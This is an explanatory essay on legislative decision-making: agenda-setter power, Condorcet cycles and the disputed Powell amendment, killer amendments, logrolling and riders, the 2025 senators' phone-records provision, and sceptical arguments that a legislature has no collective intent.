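Whether a situation is manipulable depends partly on the number of issues. With one issue, it usually isn't, because the median member blocks any move from the median ideal towards the agenda setter's. With two, it isn't if the agenda setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the members' ideal points enclose. With three or more, almost every situation is manipulable if everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal, even when the members nearly agree with each other and the agenda setter's ideal is far from theirs. The agenda setter can therefore gain power by adding an issue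 to a bill, even one on which she already has what she wants.

She can also gain power by bringing in money. Suppose three members start with 34, 33 and 33 units, the chair starts with nothing, and she has three rounds in which to propose a new division. Members vote against anything that doesn't make them better off in the end.

| Round | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
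| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 35 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 97 |

Member 1 votes for the proposal in round 1, though it would leave him with nothing if it stood. If he helped to reject it, the chair would still have two rounds left and could reach the division in the round 2 row, where Member 1 gets one unit and Member 2 gets none. If they accept it, Member 1 ends up with two units and Member 2 with one. The same two members therefore vote for all three proposals, and the chair takes 97 of the 100 units. Ali and colleagues show that when benefits can be divided this way, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires up to two-thirds of the votes.

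This result depends on the deadline. In the final round, members know that whatever they accept will stand. If the chair could always make another proposal, they would have to worry about what she would do next. Earlier work by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann showed that unlimited reconsideration severely constrains her. In the four-option example, she would get only her third choice.

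The model also assumes that one person makes every proposal and that everyone can predict how everyone else will vote. Ali and colleagues leave open how much members could weaken the proposer by forming blocs that she can't play off against each other. In most legislatures, parties already are such blocs, but the largest party's leaders often control the agenda too.

### Do party leaders control the agenda?

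If majorities can keep shifting, it is hard to explain why parties last. As *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* explains, a party can deliver benefits to its members only through votes in the legislature, and a new majority could always form and vote for something else. One answer is that the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote.

The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins developed this idea for the US House. They argued that the majority party acts as a cartel, whose leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of the party's members oppose it. Much of their evidence comes from roll rates. A party is "rolled" when a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. If the theory is correct, this should almost never happen to the majority party, and in the House it is rare. It happens much more often to the minority party.

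But the majority party could have a lower roll rate than the minority even if its leaders didn't control the agenda. Suppose the chamber's median member is at 55 on a 0 to 100 scale, the majority's median member is at 70 and the minority's is at 25. If any member can propose anything, every policy moves to 55. Most of the majority would object only if the old policy was between 55 and 85, while most of the minority would object if it was below 55. If old policies are spread evenly over the scale, the minority is rolled on 55 per cent of bills and the majority on 30 per cent.

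This is still much more often than almost never. But old policies aren't spread evenly, because earlier legislatures have moved many of them. If few remain between 55 and 85, the majority party will rarely be rolled, whether or not its leaders block anything. We therefore can't tell from a low roll rate whether the party is powerful or members are simply voting for what they prefer.

Wikisum's *Party Power or Preferences*, an anonymous summary of a 2010 article by Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins, adds a third possibility: leaders might persuade members to support bills they would otherwise oppose. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare legislatures whose members have similar preferences but whose leaders have different powers. The American states are useful for this because their rules vary. Crosson (2019) argued in *Stalemate in the States* that the power to set the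 voting calendar gives the majority party's leaders an extra veto over changes in the law.

Other evidence from the states is harder to reconcile with the cartel theory. Shor and Kistner (2008) compared the same state legislatures at different levels of polarisation. As the parties moved further apart, the majority party became more likely to pass the bills it wanted, but also more likely to be rolled. If leaders could reliably keep unwelcome bills off the floor, their party shouldn't have been rolled more often as polarisation increased. The pattern also depended on whether Democrats or Republicans were in control.

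## Have voting cycles been found in real legislatures?

If the farm bill were real, a researcher who wanted to know whether the chamber's preferences ran in a circle would rely mainly on roll calls, which record how each member voted. If members voted strategically, the original bill would have won both votes, so it would look exactly like a Condorcet winner even though most members preferred the amended bill.

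If members voted sincerely, a majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. A cycle would produce these results, but so would a majority that preferred no bill to either version. A vote between the original bill and no bill would distinguish the two cases, but the House didn't hold one. Each vote eliminates one option, so choosing among three options takes two of the three possible pairwise votes, and choosing among ten takes nine of forty-five. Researchers have to infer the majority's preference in the remaining pairs from speeches, private polls or members' votes on other bills.

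### What chance alone would produce

Theorists have often estimated how common cycles should be by assuming that every ranking is equally likely. With three voters and three options, a cycle occurs only if the voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or ACB, CBA and BAC. Three voters can hold each set in six ways, which gives the 12 cycles in 216 combinations mentioned earlier, or about 5.6 per cent. With a very large number of voters, the figure is about 8.8 per cent. Adding options makes a much bigger difference. In simulations with 25 voters, there was no Condorcet winner about 17 per cent of the time with four options and nearly half the time with ten.

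Grofman objects that the only reason to assume all rankings are equally likely is mathematical convenience, and that small departures from this assumption change the results dramatically. Under the assumption, every contest is close to a tie and chance decides the winner. But if each of 435 members independently has a 55 per cent chance of preferring A to B, A wins about 98 times in 100. If members also lean slightly towards B over C and towards A over C, a cycle becomes very unlikely, even though many members still hold each possible ranking.

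But the leanings have to be consistent with each other. In the farm bill they aren't, and adding more members in the same proportions would not remove the cycle. Grofman expects consistency because people share values and see politics in left-right terms, which competition between two parties encourages. This is plausible for most bills, but it means we can find out how often cycles occur only by studying actual legislatures, not by calculating from random rankings.

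### The Powell amendment

The most disputed example comes from 1956, when the House considered a bill to help states pay for building schools. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

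The House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). Members then voted 262 to 158 against replacing the bill with the Eisenhower administration's programme (*84th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Finally, they defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194.

Riker argued that the Powell amendment was a "killer amendment", one that passes and thereby causes a bill with majority support to fail. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins 2006) explains that a killer amendment implies a cycle if members vote sincerely, because the original bill must beat the status quo, the amended bill must beat the original, and the status quo must beat the amended bill. Riker used the term "heresthetics" for the strategy of people who are about to lose and look for a second issue that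 will split the majority against them. Here the second issue was segregation, which divided many of the Democrats who had united behind school aid.

Members voted on two of the three comparisons. They never voted on the third, between the original bill and no bill, so Riker's case depended on his belief that most southern Democrats had wanted the school money until Powell attached his condition. If everyone who voted for the amended bill would also have voted for the original, the original would have needed only sixteen of the 224 members who voted no.

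Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers questioned in 1990 whether Powell's amendment killed the bill, and so did John Gilmour in his 2001 article "The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary." If the southern Democrats had opposed the bill all along, it would have failed even without the amendment.

In *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie adds that Riker told the story in two incompatible ways. In the first, either majorities really cycled, or opponents of school aid voted for Powell's amendment to sink the bill. A member who liked the amended bill least could still have voted for the amendment because she expected the House to reject the result. If enough members did so, the 225 votes don't show that a majority preferred the amended bill to the original. The original might have been a Condorcet winner that lost through strategic voting.

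In his second version, Riker dropped the claim of a natural cycle. He then had to explain why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation didn't vote strategically themselves, by rejecting the amendment to save the bill. His answer was that their constituents wouldn't have accepted it. But Mackie points out that the same issues came to a vote in 1957, and the same members did vote strategically against a desegregation amendment. He thinks this refutes the second version. The 1957 votes do make it hard to believe that constituents left these members no choice, though members may have been more willing to take the risk after watching the bill fail in 1956. The votes are weaker evidence about whether the original bill had a majority the year before.

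Better evidence on that question comes from whip counts, the private polls that party leaders conduct before important votes (Evans, *Growing the vote*). In 2003, Lawrence Evans and three colleagues reported on counts that earlier researchers hadn't been able to use. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, the leaders had listed many southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" on the school bill without Powell's condition, enough for it to pass easily. Evans and his colleagues concluded that there had been a cycle after all.

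The counts make it likely that Powell's amendment killed the bill. They record what members told their leaders in private, which isn't the same as a vote but is much better evidence of how members would have voted than Riker's guess or his critics' doubts. It is less certain that there was a cycle, because the counts on the original bill can't show how many of the 225 votes for Powell's amendment were sincere.

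Riker also reconstructed a cycle from the House's 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in territory acquired from Mexico, and another from the DePew amendment, which concerned a plan for the direct election of senators. He argued that a cycle lay behind Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860 too, though that would be evidence about voters, not Congress. Mackie disputes all of these cases in his book. As with the Powell amendment, the difficulty is generally that someone has to fill in preferences that nobody recorded, and the cycle may depend on how they do it.

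### Searching for killer amendments

A famous example can't show how common something is, so Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, collected 76 alleged killer amendments from the Congresses of 1993 to 1996. He traced each bill's fate in the archives and tested whether members had departed from their usual voting patterns. He couldn't attribute the defeat of any bill to one of these amendments, and he found hardly any identifiable strategic voting.

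Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, asked why any killer amendment should succeed, given that the bill's supporters can vote the amendment down. They added two cases from the years after the Civil War. In one, a race-related amendment killed a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, and two months later the House voted on the bill in its original form. This case is unusually good evidence because there is normally no vote on the original bill to compare with.

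All five successful killer amendments that scholars had identified by then concerned race. Finocchiaro and Jenkins explain the pattern by what members can defend to their constituents. If an issue is important to voters and easy to understand, a member who votes the "wrong" way on an amendment will struggle to explain that she did it to save the bill. So she may vote sincerely and let the bill die.

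Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched the House's roll calls from 1953 to 2004. Members had defeated 134 measures in a recorded final vote, but only 26 after adopting an amendment by roll call. To narrow the list, they used NOMINATE scores, which place each member on one or more scales based on her votes. If an amendment only makes a bill more liberal or more conservative, roughly the same line through the members' positions should separate supporters from opponents on both the amendment and the bill. A killer amendment brings in a second issue, so the angle of the line should change between the two votes.

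It turned by about 30 degrees for the Powell amendment and by about 90 degrees in 1983, when the House amended a spending bill to stop government health benefits from paying for abortions unless the mother's life was in danger. Republicans still opposed the bill, some liberal Democrats who would otherwise have supported it voted no, and it failed.

These statistical tests left eight cases. After reading the debates and the press coverage, Finocchiaro and Jenkins concluded that at most five were likely killer amendments, including the Powell amendment and the abortion amendment. Another was an amendment to a 1974 sugar bill, in which pro-labour Democrats added protections for field workers and lost Republican votes. One of the five is a killer only in a loose sense, because it amended an alternative version of a budget and may have caused that version to lose.

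The list has only five cases in more than fifty years, but it can't be used to estimate how often preferences cycle, because it would leave out cycles in which the killer amendment was never proposed or was defeated. Leaders may keep a bill off the floor because they expect such an amendment, or make a deal with the member who threatens to propose it. The bill's supporters may also defeat the amendment by voting strategically, as they did in the farm bill example.

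The searches also miss the cycles that matter most to a judge, which are those over bills that passed. A killer amendment leaves no statute to interpret, so nobody will ask a court what the school bill of 1956 meant. If the chamber had voted on the farm bill in a different order, one of the two versions would have become law, and a search for bills that failed after an amendment would have missed it.

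All of the likely killer amendments date from before the mid-1980s, when the majority party began to restrict amendments more tightly. Wilkerson studied later Congresses, so his result could mean either that members' preferences rarely cycled or that leaders had become better at stopping the amendments that would have exposed a cycle.

### Other parliaments, and elections

Researchers have proposed cases outside the United States too. Two are from the Dutch parliament, a 1995 decision about the Borssele nuclear power station and a case from 1996. A Norwegian analysis covers parliament's votes on an airport in October 1992. Legislatures with several parties suit this research because parties often announce what they want and vote as blocs, so researchers need to reconstruct only a handful of rankings. But a party may conceal its second choice, and a mistake about one large party can create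 or remove a cycle in the reconstruction.

In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen reviewed studies covering 265 elections and other votes, large and small. Condorcet's paradox occurred in 25 of them, or 9.4 per cent. This figure is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to write about a vote if they find a paradox in it. Van Deemen thought the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled. In *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), William Gehrlein had concluded from a similar review that the paradox didn't appear to be widespread, although it had clearly occurred in some actual elections.

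The largest recent study, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella 2025), uses surveys in which people rated parties or presidential candidates on an eleven-point scale after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Barbaro and Kurella worked out each person's ranking from the ratings and simulated every one-against-one contest. They found no cycle at the top in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

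They also looked for cycles below the winner. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five (0.06 per cent) produced a cycle, whereas random rankings would be expected to produce about 700.

Barbaro and Kurella report similar results from two other recent studies. Lachat and Laslier (2024) found almost no cycles among parties. Desai and Kalandrakis (2025) examined 196 parliamentary elections and found that usually no party strictly beat every other, but every election had at least one party that no other party beat. The lack of an outright winner therefore doesn't necessarily mean that there is a cycle.

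These studies are strong evidence against using random rankings to predict what people want. They are less informative about legislation, because voters choose from a short list of parties that they can't redesign. A legislator who dislikes a bill can write an amendment to split its supporters, as in Riker's account of how losers look for a second issue. Daniel Bochsler's 2010 paper on a Swiss case, *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, has the same limitation, since Barbaro and Kurella count it as a study of a referendum.

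In about half of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed three separate dimensions to describe how people rated the parties. This is surprising because McKelvey's theorem suggests that majorities should cycle when there are several issues. The theorem's scope may explain the result, since it covers every possible policy, while a choice among a few fixed positions can easily have a clear winner.

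### If one line predicts most votes

Roll-call votes provide another argument against frequent cycles, one that doesn't depend on the missing comparisons. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who developed the NOMINATE scores, found that members' positions on a single, roughly left-right line predict how most members of Congress vote on most roll calls. For each roll call, the method finds the cut in the line that best separates yes votes from no votes. If members' preferences over bills are single-peaked along such a line, Black's theorem rules out a cycle.

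But roll calls can fit a line perfectly even when preferences cycle. Suppose the farm blocs vote sincerely and are placed on a line in the order small-farm, savings, large-farm. On the amendment, the small-farm and savings blocs vote together, so a cut between the savings and large-farm blocs predicts all 435 votes. On the final vote, the savings and large-farm blocs join to defeat the bill, so a cut between the small-farm and savings blocs again predicts all 435. Only a vote between the original bill and no bill would not fit the line, because the savings bloc would be in the middle with opponents on both sides, but the chamber never holds that vote.

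Poole and Rosenthal fitted their line to hundreds of roll calls, so a second issue that often came to a vote would have produced many errors. But party leaders may keep such issues from coming to a vote. *The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias*, a study of House amendments, notes that all major bills need a special rule from the Rules Committee before they reach the floor, and that these rules often strictly limit amendments. If leaders mainly allow votes that divide the parties along familiar lines, the record will look one-dimensional whatever members think about other issues. The Senate would make a better test because, according to *Interbranch Warfare*, a study of how the two chambers handle amendments, it has no comparable tool.

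Party discipline could have the same effect. Members who vote with their party out of loyalty or fear will appear close together on the line even if they disagree. William & Mary, where Evans teaches, reports his observation that important roll calls usually split along party lines, but the split alone doesn't show why members voted as they did. His archive of whip counts may help separate the explanations. Evans says in *Whip Counts* that it covers more than 650 counts and nearly 150,000 positions taken by individual members. Since leaders take these counts before a vote, researchers can compare what members said they wanted with how they voted.

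Even so, the fit is real. It would be much worse if every vote that leaders allowed split the parties in a new way, as one would expect if majorities were constantly re-forming around different issues. The fit is good evidence about the choices Congress actually makes, but poor evidence about how members would rank alternatives that never reach the floor.

Together, the studies make it hard to defend the claim that majority rule in legislatures is generally chaotic. A judge has no good reason to assume that a cycle lies behind an ordinary statute, and a lawyer who claims that one does should be able to say which majority preferred what. But much of the case against collective intent doesn't depend on cycles. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter could move spending far from what the median member wanted, even though no cycle was possible.

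## How does a provision become law without majority support of its own?

Legislators usually care much more about some proposals than others, so they can gain by trading votes. In such a trade, called logrolling, a legislator supports something she mildly dislikes in return for support on something she badly wants.

Suppose a legislature of three is considering a harbour in Member 1's district (project X) and an airport in Member 2's (project Y). Each figure is what an outcome is worth to a member after her district has paid its share of the cost.

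| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total | Vote against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour (X) | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
| Airport (Y) | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

Neither project can pass by itself. But if Members 1 and 2 agree to vote for both, each comes out ahead by 1. The harbour and the airport then both pass, at a total loss of 2, even though two of the three members oppose each project.

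Suppose instead that each project is worth 5 to its own district rather than 3. Each still fails alone by two votes to one, and the package still passes by two to one. But the package is now worth 3, 3 and −4 to the three districts, a total gain of 2. The votes are the same in both cases, so the roll call doesn't show whether the trade did more good than harm.

### Why a trade implies a cycle

With either set of figures, the package would lose to the airport alone, because Member 2 would keep his airport without paying for the harbour and Member 3 would pay for one project instead of two. The airport alone would lose to doing nothing, and doing nothing would lose to the package, so majority preferences form a cycle.

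The economist Peter Bernholz showed in the 1970s that if a majority would reject each of two proposals by itself, such as an airport and a harbour, but accept them together, majority preferences must form a cycle. He assumed that preferences are separable, meaning that whether a member wants the airport doesn't depend on whether the harbour goes ahead. The majority that would vote down the airport without the harbour would therefore also vote it down with the harbour, so the harbour alone beats the package. Doing nothing beats the harbour alone, and the package beats doing nothing.

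Koehler (1975) went further in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, arguing that the conditions for vote trading and for cyclical majorities are logically equivalent. This can't be true of every cycle, since the three farm blocs cycle over versions of a single bill without trading anything.

A provision that would fail alone can also pass when legislators' preferences aren't separable. A bridge and the road leading to it, for example, might each be worthless without the other. A majority could reject either one alone and still prefer the pair to every alternative, with no cycle and no bargain. So a judge who learns that a clause would have failed by itself can't conclude that legislators traded votes to pass it.

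Bernholz's result implies that if members often trade votes on unrelated projects, cycles are common too. The searches for killer amendments would have missed these cycles, because those searches left out the enacted statutes that contain them. How often members trade is hard to establish. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) explains that both sides of a deal want to keep it secret, and that most empirical work covers only a few votes or a few legislators.

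### Does trading help or hurt?

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended logrolling in 1962. Majority voting gives the same weight to a member who barely cares about a project as to one whose district depends on it. Trading lets members show how strongly they feel by giving up votes they value less for votes they value more. In the version of the example where each project is worth 5, simple majority voting would have rejected two worthwhile projects.

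Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, accepted that trades benefit the traders but pointed to the cost for everyone else, such as the 4 that Member 3 loses. They thought occasional trading was probably beneficial. Their worry was systematic trading, which can leave every member worse off, including the traders. To see how, suppose there are six projects and each pair of members makes a trade like the one above, with each project worth 3 to its own district:

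| Trade | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Members 2 and 3 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Members 1 and 3 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each trade benefits both partners, yet all three members would have been better off if nobody had traded. Refusing to trade doesn't protect a member, who still loses 4 when the other two trade. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can arise even under a unanimity rule.

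If each project is worth 5, however, the same three trades leave everyone 2 better off. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the empirical question of whether the projects members trade for are usually worth more than they cost. A member whose district gets the whole benefit of a project but pays only part of its cost has a reason to want it even if it costs more than it is worth.

The more recent *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, by Casella and Palfrey, treats votes as things that members can hand over to each other. For example, Member 1 gives Member 2 her vote on the airport and receives his vote on the harbour. Casella and Palfrey prove that, with separable preferences, there is always a finite series of trades after which nobody can gain by trading again. Trading can therefore end even when majority preferences form a cycle.

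If any group of members may trade, the result is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help one member without hurting another. This rules out the outcome in the last table, because all three members would agree to cancel their trades. The original bargain, with its total loss of 2, is still possible because cancelling it would hurt Members 1 and 2. Trading also does not reliably lead to the Condorcet winner when there is one, except when there are only three voters or two issues.

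Casella and Palfrey also had people trade votes in a laboratory. Participants ended up with roughly the votes that the theory predicted, but the experiment only weakly supported the theory's account of how they would trade to reach that result.

Letting people buy votes would also allow them to register how strongly they feel. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, modelled a group that buys and sells votes before deciding a single yes-or-no question. In the equilibrium they found, whenever votes are traded, one person ends up controlling the decision, and at least in large groups the members do worse overall than under ordinary majority voting. The outcome reflects the buyer's strong feelings but not the weaker feelings of many others. This result doesn't carry over directly to members who swap one vote for another.

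### Trades, riders and omnibus bills

A trade across separate bills depends on trust. Once the airport has passed, Member 2 has no immediate reason to vote for the harbour, although he may want Member 1 to deal with him again. An omnibus bill, which joins many measures under one final vote, removes this risk because both projects pass or fail together. It also leaves a recorded majority only for the whole bill, whereas a trade across separate bills leaves one for each project, even though some members of each majority voted insincerely.

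A rider is a provision attached to an unrelated bill that is likely to pass. It can become law without any vote trading. Suppose a bill to fund the government is worth 10 to each of the three members, and a rider is worth 5 to Member 1 and −3 to each of the others. With the rider attached, the bill is worth 15, 7 and 7. If the only alternative is a shutdown, all three vote yes, even though two oppose the rider.

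The bill without the rider would beat every other option in a majority vote, so there is no cycle. It doesn't become law, because it never gets a vote. Whoever attaches the rider can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, like the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, and the worse a shutdown would be, the more they can add to the bill and still have it pass.

Spending bills are therefore well suited to carrying provisions that lack majority support of their own. Congress is supposed to pass twelve spending bills a year, but from 1997 to 2025 it never finished all twelve on time, and it often combined several as a deadline approached. The December 2020 package combined all twelve with pandemic relief and many unrelated measures, and ran to 5,593 pages.

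The number of laws Congress passed fell from 906 in 1947–48 to fewer than 300 in 2023–24, while individual laws grew much longer. Bundling is one reason, but these figures don't measure it precisely. A long law may deal with only one subject, and Congress may pass fewer laws because its members agree less.

### The senators' phone records

In November 2025, Congress ended a 43-day shutdown by passing a law that covered several subjects, the *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs, and Extensions Act, 2026*. Section 213, in the part that funds Congress, dealt with senators' phone records.

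Jack Smith, the special counsel who investigated Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, obtained phone records of Republican members of Congress. Associated Press' *Republican lawmakers grill telecom officials over phone records access in Trump investigation* (2026) cites Senator Chuck Grassley's figure of 20 current or former members. The records showed when calls took place and how long they lasted, but not their content.

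Section 213 required service providers to tell senators if investigators seized or subpoenaed the senators' data. According to CBS News' *House amends funding package to repeal law allowing senators to sue*, senators could claim $500,000 for each violation, and the section applied retroactively to 2022, so it covered Smith's subpoenas. The section did not give members of the House the same right.

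John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, added the section during the talks to end the shutdown, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, approved it, as Fox News reported in *House jams Senate by attaching repeal of Jack Smith provision*. A week after the law passed, Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, told the House that the section hadn't gone through a committee in either chamber. "Nobody in the House supported this language," he said, according to the Congressional Record (2025).

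All but two House Republicans had nevertheless voted for the bill. Scott said that they had to choose between opening the government and keeping it closed. Joseph Morelle, a Democrat, replied that there had been a third option, an amendment to remove the section. Republicans on the Rules Committee had refused to allow a vote on it, though he was certain it would have passed. The amendment would also have sent the bill back to the Senate while the government stayed shut.

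On 19 November 2025, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the section (House Republican Cloakroom, *Wednesday, November 19th, 2025*, 2025). Even these members had different reasons. Bryan Steil objected to politicians enriching themselves, Chip Roy thought any such right should belong to all Americans, and Harriet Hageman thought senators could already sue under existing law.

Members may have opposed the section less strongly a week earlier than the vote suggests. The section had become an embarrassment by the time of the vote, and Morelle suspected that the repeal was "all for show" because the Senate might never take it up. But Roy said that he and Scott had raised the problem immediately in the Rules Committee, and no one in the debate defended the section.

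The next day, Senator Lindsey Graham, one of the senators whose records Smith had obtained, blocked the repeal in the Senate. *GOP's Graham Stops Repeal of Payout That May Reap Him Millions* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he planned to sue for "tens of millions" of dollars. Thune proposed paying any damages to the Treasury instead, but the Senate didn't make the change.

The House then used the Senate's own method, attaching the repeal on 22 January 2026 to a large spending package that Congress had to pass by the end of the month to avoid another shutdown. The vote was 427 to 0, according to Newsmax's *House Unanimously Kills Senators' Lawsuit Measure* (2026). "You jammed me, Speaker Johnson," Graham complained, quoted in Fox News' *Government shutdown looms as Senate deal stalls amid heated political rhetoric*.

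The Senate replaced the package's homeland security budget with a two-week extension but kept the repeal, as Roll Call's *Senate spending deal runs into 'hotline' headwinds* (2026) explains. Graham delayed the vote, saying that he no longer stood to gain financially. He also, in effect, asked for a trade across bills by demanding a later vote on a bill for conservatives whose phone records investigators had obtained (Washington Times, 2026).

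The Senate passed the package by 71 to 29 and the House by 217 to 214, and Trump signed it on 3 February, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs FY26 Funding Package to End Partial Shutdown*. The repeal, which no House member had voted against in January, passed in a bill that 214 of them opposed. We can't infer what the chamber thought of senators' phone records from the margin on either the November law or the February law.

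In September 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn sued Smith over the records for a symbolic $1, as Walker (2026) reports in *Jack Smith faces new lawsuit over congressional phone records*. Her case rests mainly on the Constitution, and Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026) describes it as separate from the Senate's provision.

### Would a single-subject rule help?

The constitutions of more than forty American states limit each bill to a single subject, largely to prevent riders and logrolling. The US Constitution has no such rule. If it did, and if courts enforced it, section 213 could hardly have become law in the same bill as farm programmes and veterans' hospitals.

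A rule like this is much less effective against a bill that combines the harbour and the airport, since a court might decide that both belong to the subject of transport. It also can't stop members from trading votes across separate bills. Where it does work, it prevents trades that raise the total as well as those that lower it.

The effect of the single-subject rule depends largely on how broadly judges define a subject. Most of the evidence comes from ballot initiatives, to which many states apply the same rule. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen found in 2010 that, in states whose courts enforce the rule aggressively, judges were much more likely to uphold initiatives that matched their probable political views. Michael Gilbert found in 2011 that both the number of subjects in a measure and judges' ideology influenced their rulings, so the rule has some force in court. Neither study measures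 how many bargains legislators abandon because of the rule, so neither shows whether it restrains them.

### Whose purpose does a bargain serve?

The November 2025 law as a whole was plainly meant to reopen the government. That purpose wouldn't help a judge interpret section 213, because the government would reopen however she read it. Suppose a senator had sued over one subpoena that covered three of her phone lines, and the section's wording left it unclear whether she was owed $500,000 or $1.5 million. Steil told the House that the sum applied to each instance of data retrieval, while Scott said it was "per account, per occurrence".

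A judge could look for the purpose of the section instead. Thune said it would protect the Senate as an institution and hold the Justice Department accountable, a purpose that might favour the larger sum. But that was the sponsors' purpose, and the House members who voted for the bill accepted the section to end the shutdown. Roy claimed that Senate Democrats had agreed to the section only if it covered nobody outside the Senate.

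The U.S. Congress gave a little guidance on how to read the law. Section 3 provides that "this Act" normally refers only to the division in which it appears, which is a reason not to treat the divisions as a single whole. Section 4 gives official standing to an explanatory statement about how to allocate the money and implement three of the divisions, including the one that contains section 213. But the chair of a Senate committee submitted that statement, so it is poor evidence of what the House wanted.

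Most provisions in a large spending law do have majority support of their own. A majority may well have wanted to fund veterans' hospitals, for example, and a judge can reasonably read that provision in light of what hospitals are for. Attributing an intent to the legislature is hardest for provisions that some members accepted only to get something else.

In the harbour and airport example, suppose the bill leaves it unclear whether the airport should have one runway or two, and a judge chooses two because the purpose of the clause is to improve air travel. If the second runway leaves Member 1 worse off by another 2, her gain of 1 from the bargain becomes a loss of 1. She would have refused the deal on those terms, and without her vote there would have been no airport.

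## Does it follow that a legislature has no intent?

A judge who reads the airport clause as allowing two runways may undo the bargain that produced it. She could avoid this if she knew what the members would have agreed to. Easterbrook and Shepsle argued that a legislature has no intent on questions like this one.

Easterbrook's *Statutes' Domains* (1983) is about questions that a statute leaves unresolved. According to *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, a later article on it, he began by asking when a court should interpret a statute and when it should hold instead that the statute doesn't apply. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo (1994) quote his central passage in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*. He wrote that because legislatures have many members, "they do not have 'intents' or 'designs'". He argued that even a court that knew every legislator's complete preferences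 couldn't say what the body would have done with a proposal it never considered, because whoever controls the agenda can affect the outcome. Logrolling was a further problem for him, since a vote for a package doesn't reveal what a member thinks of each part.

Shepsle's *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) starts from Arrow's theorem. He argued that majority rule can't guarantee coherent choices and that the outcome of legislative deliberation "may be arbitrary". He called legislative intent an "internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

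Together, their arguments come to this:

1. A legislature's intent, if it has one, is some combination of its members' preferences.
2. Majority preferences can cycle, and then there may be no version of a bill that beats all the others.
3. Even without a cycle, the result can depend on who sets the agenda and which votes members trade.
4. The enacted text therefore doesn't show how a majority would have ranked the alternatives.
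5. So a judge can't work out how the legislature would have decided a question it never considered, even if she knows every member's preferences.
6. So the legislature has no intent on that question.

The farm bill and the harbour bargain support steps 2 and 3. Step 1 is an assumption about what intentions are, and the last step is an inference from what a judge can work out to what exists.

Boudreau, McCubbins and Rodriguez, in *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance*, distinguish three questions: whether groups can have intentions, whether judges can discover a legislature's intent, and whether that intent should affect how they read a statute. Sceptics sometimes answer one as if it were another. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote in 1989 that collective outcomes are "probably meaningless because it is impossible to be certain" that the procedure didn't produce them.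 But uncertainty about whether an outcome reflects what members wanted isn't evidence that it doesn't. Manning puts the sceptical position more carefully, as the view that in hard cases interpreters can't reasonably expect to identify what Congress decided, which is compatible with Congress having decided something.

### How much depends on the word "often"

Shepsle also claimed that incoherence will "often" mean that no alternative is collectively best. As Lupia and McCubbins object, Arrow's theorem doesn't imply "often", and the surveys and roll calls provide little evidence for it.

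A sceptic who relies on Arrow's theorem can therefore say only that members' preferences on an ordinary statute may have cycled. This is a good reason not to treat every enacted text as the will of the majority. But the idea of legislative intent is still coherent, just as the idea of a winner is coherent even though a contest can end in a tie.

### What happens when change is costly

Lupia and McCubbins also object that the theorems of Condorcet and McKelvey leave out the time and effort needed to change the law. In their own model, every attempt at change requires both from members, while keeping the status quo requires neither.

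They attribute these costs to the limits of human attention, energy and persuasion, which members can't change by vote. This is meant to avoid Riker's objection to Shepsle that rules can't explain stability because members can change the rules.

Suppose the ideal points of three members lie 40 units from the status quo, at equal angles around it. Without costs, each member supports any bill within 40 units of her ideal, and many bills satisfy two of the three. Lupia and McCubbins give member A a cost equal to a quarter of her distance from the status quo, member B a cost equal to half of his, and member C no cost. A now supports only bills within 30 units of her ideal and B only those within 20, so only a few bills can pass, all with the support of A and C. If A's cost rises to three-quarters of her distance, she supports only bills within 10 units. No bill then has two supporters, so the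 status quo is stable.

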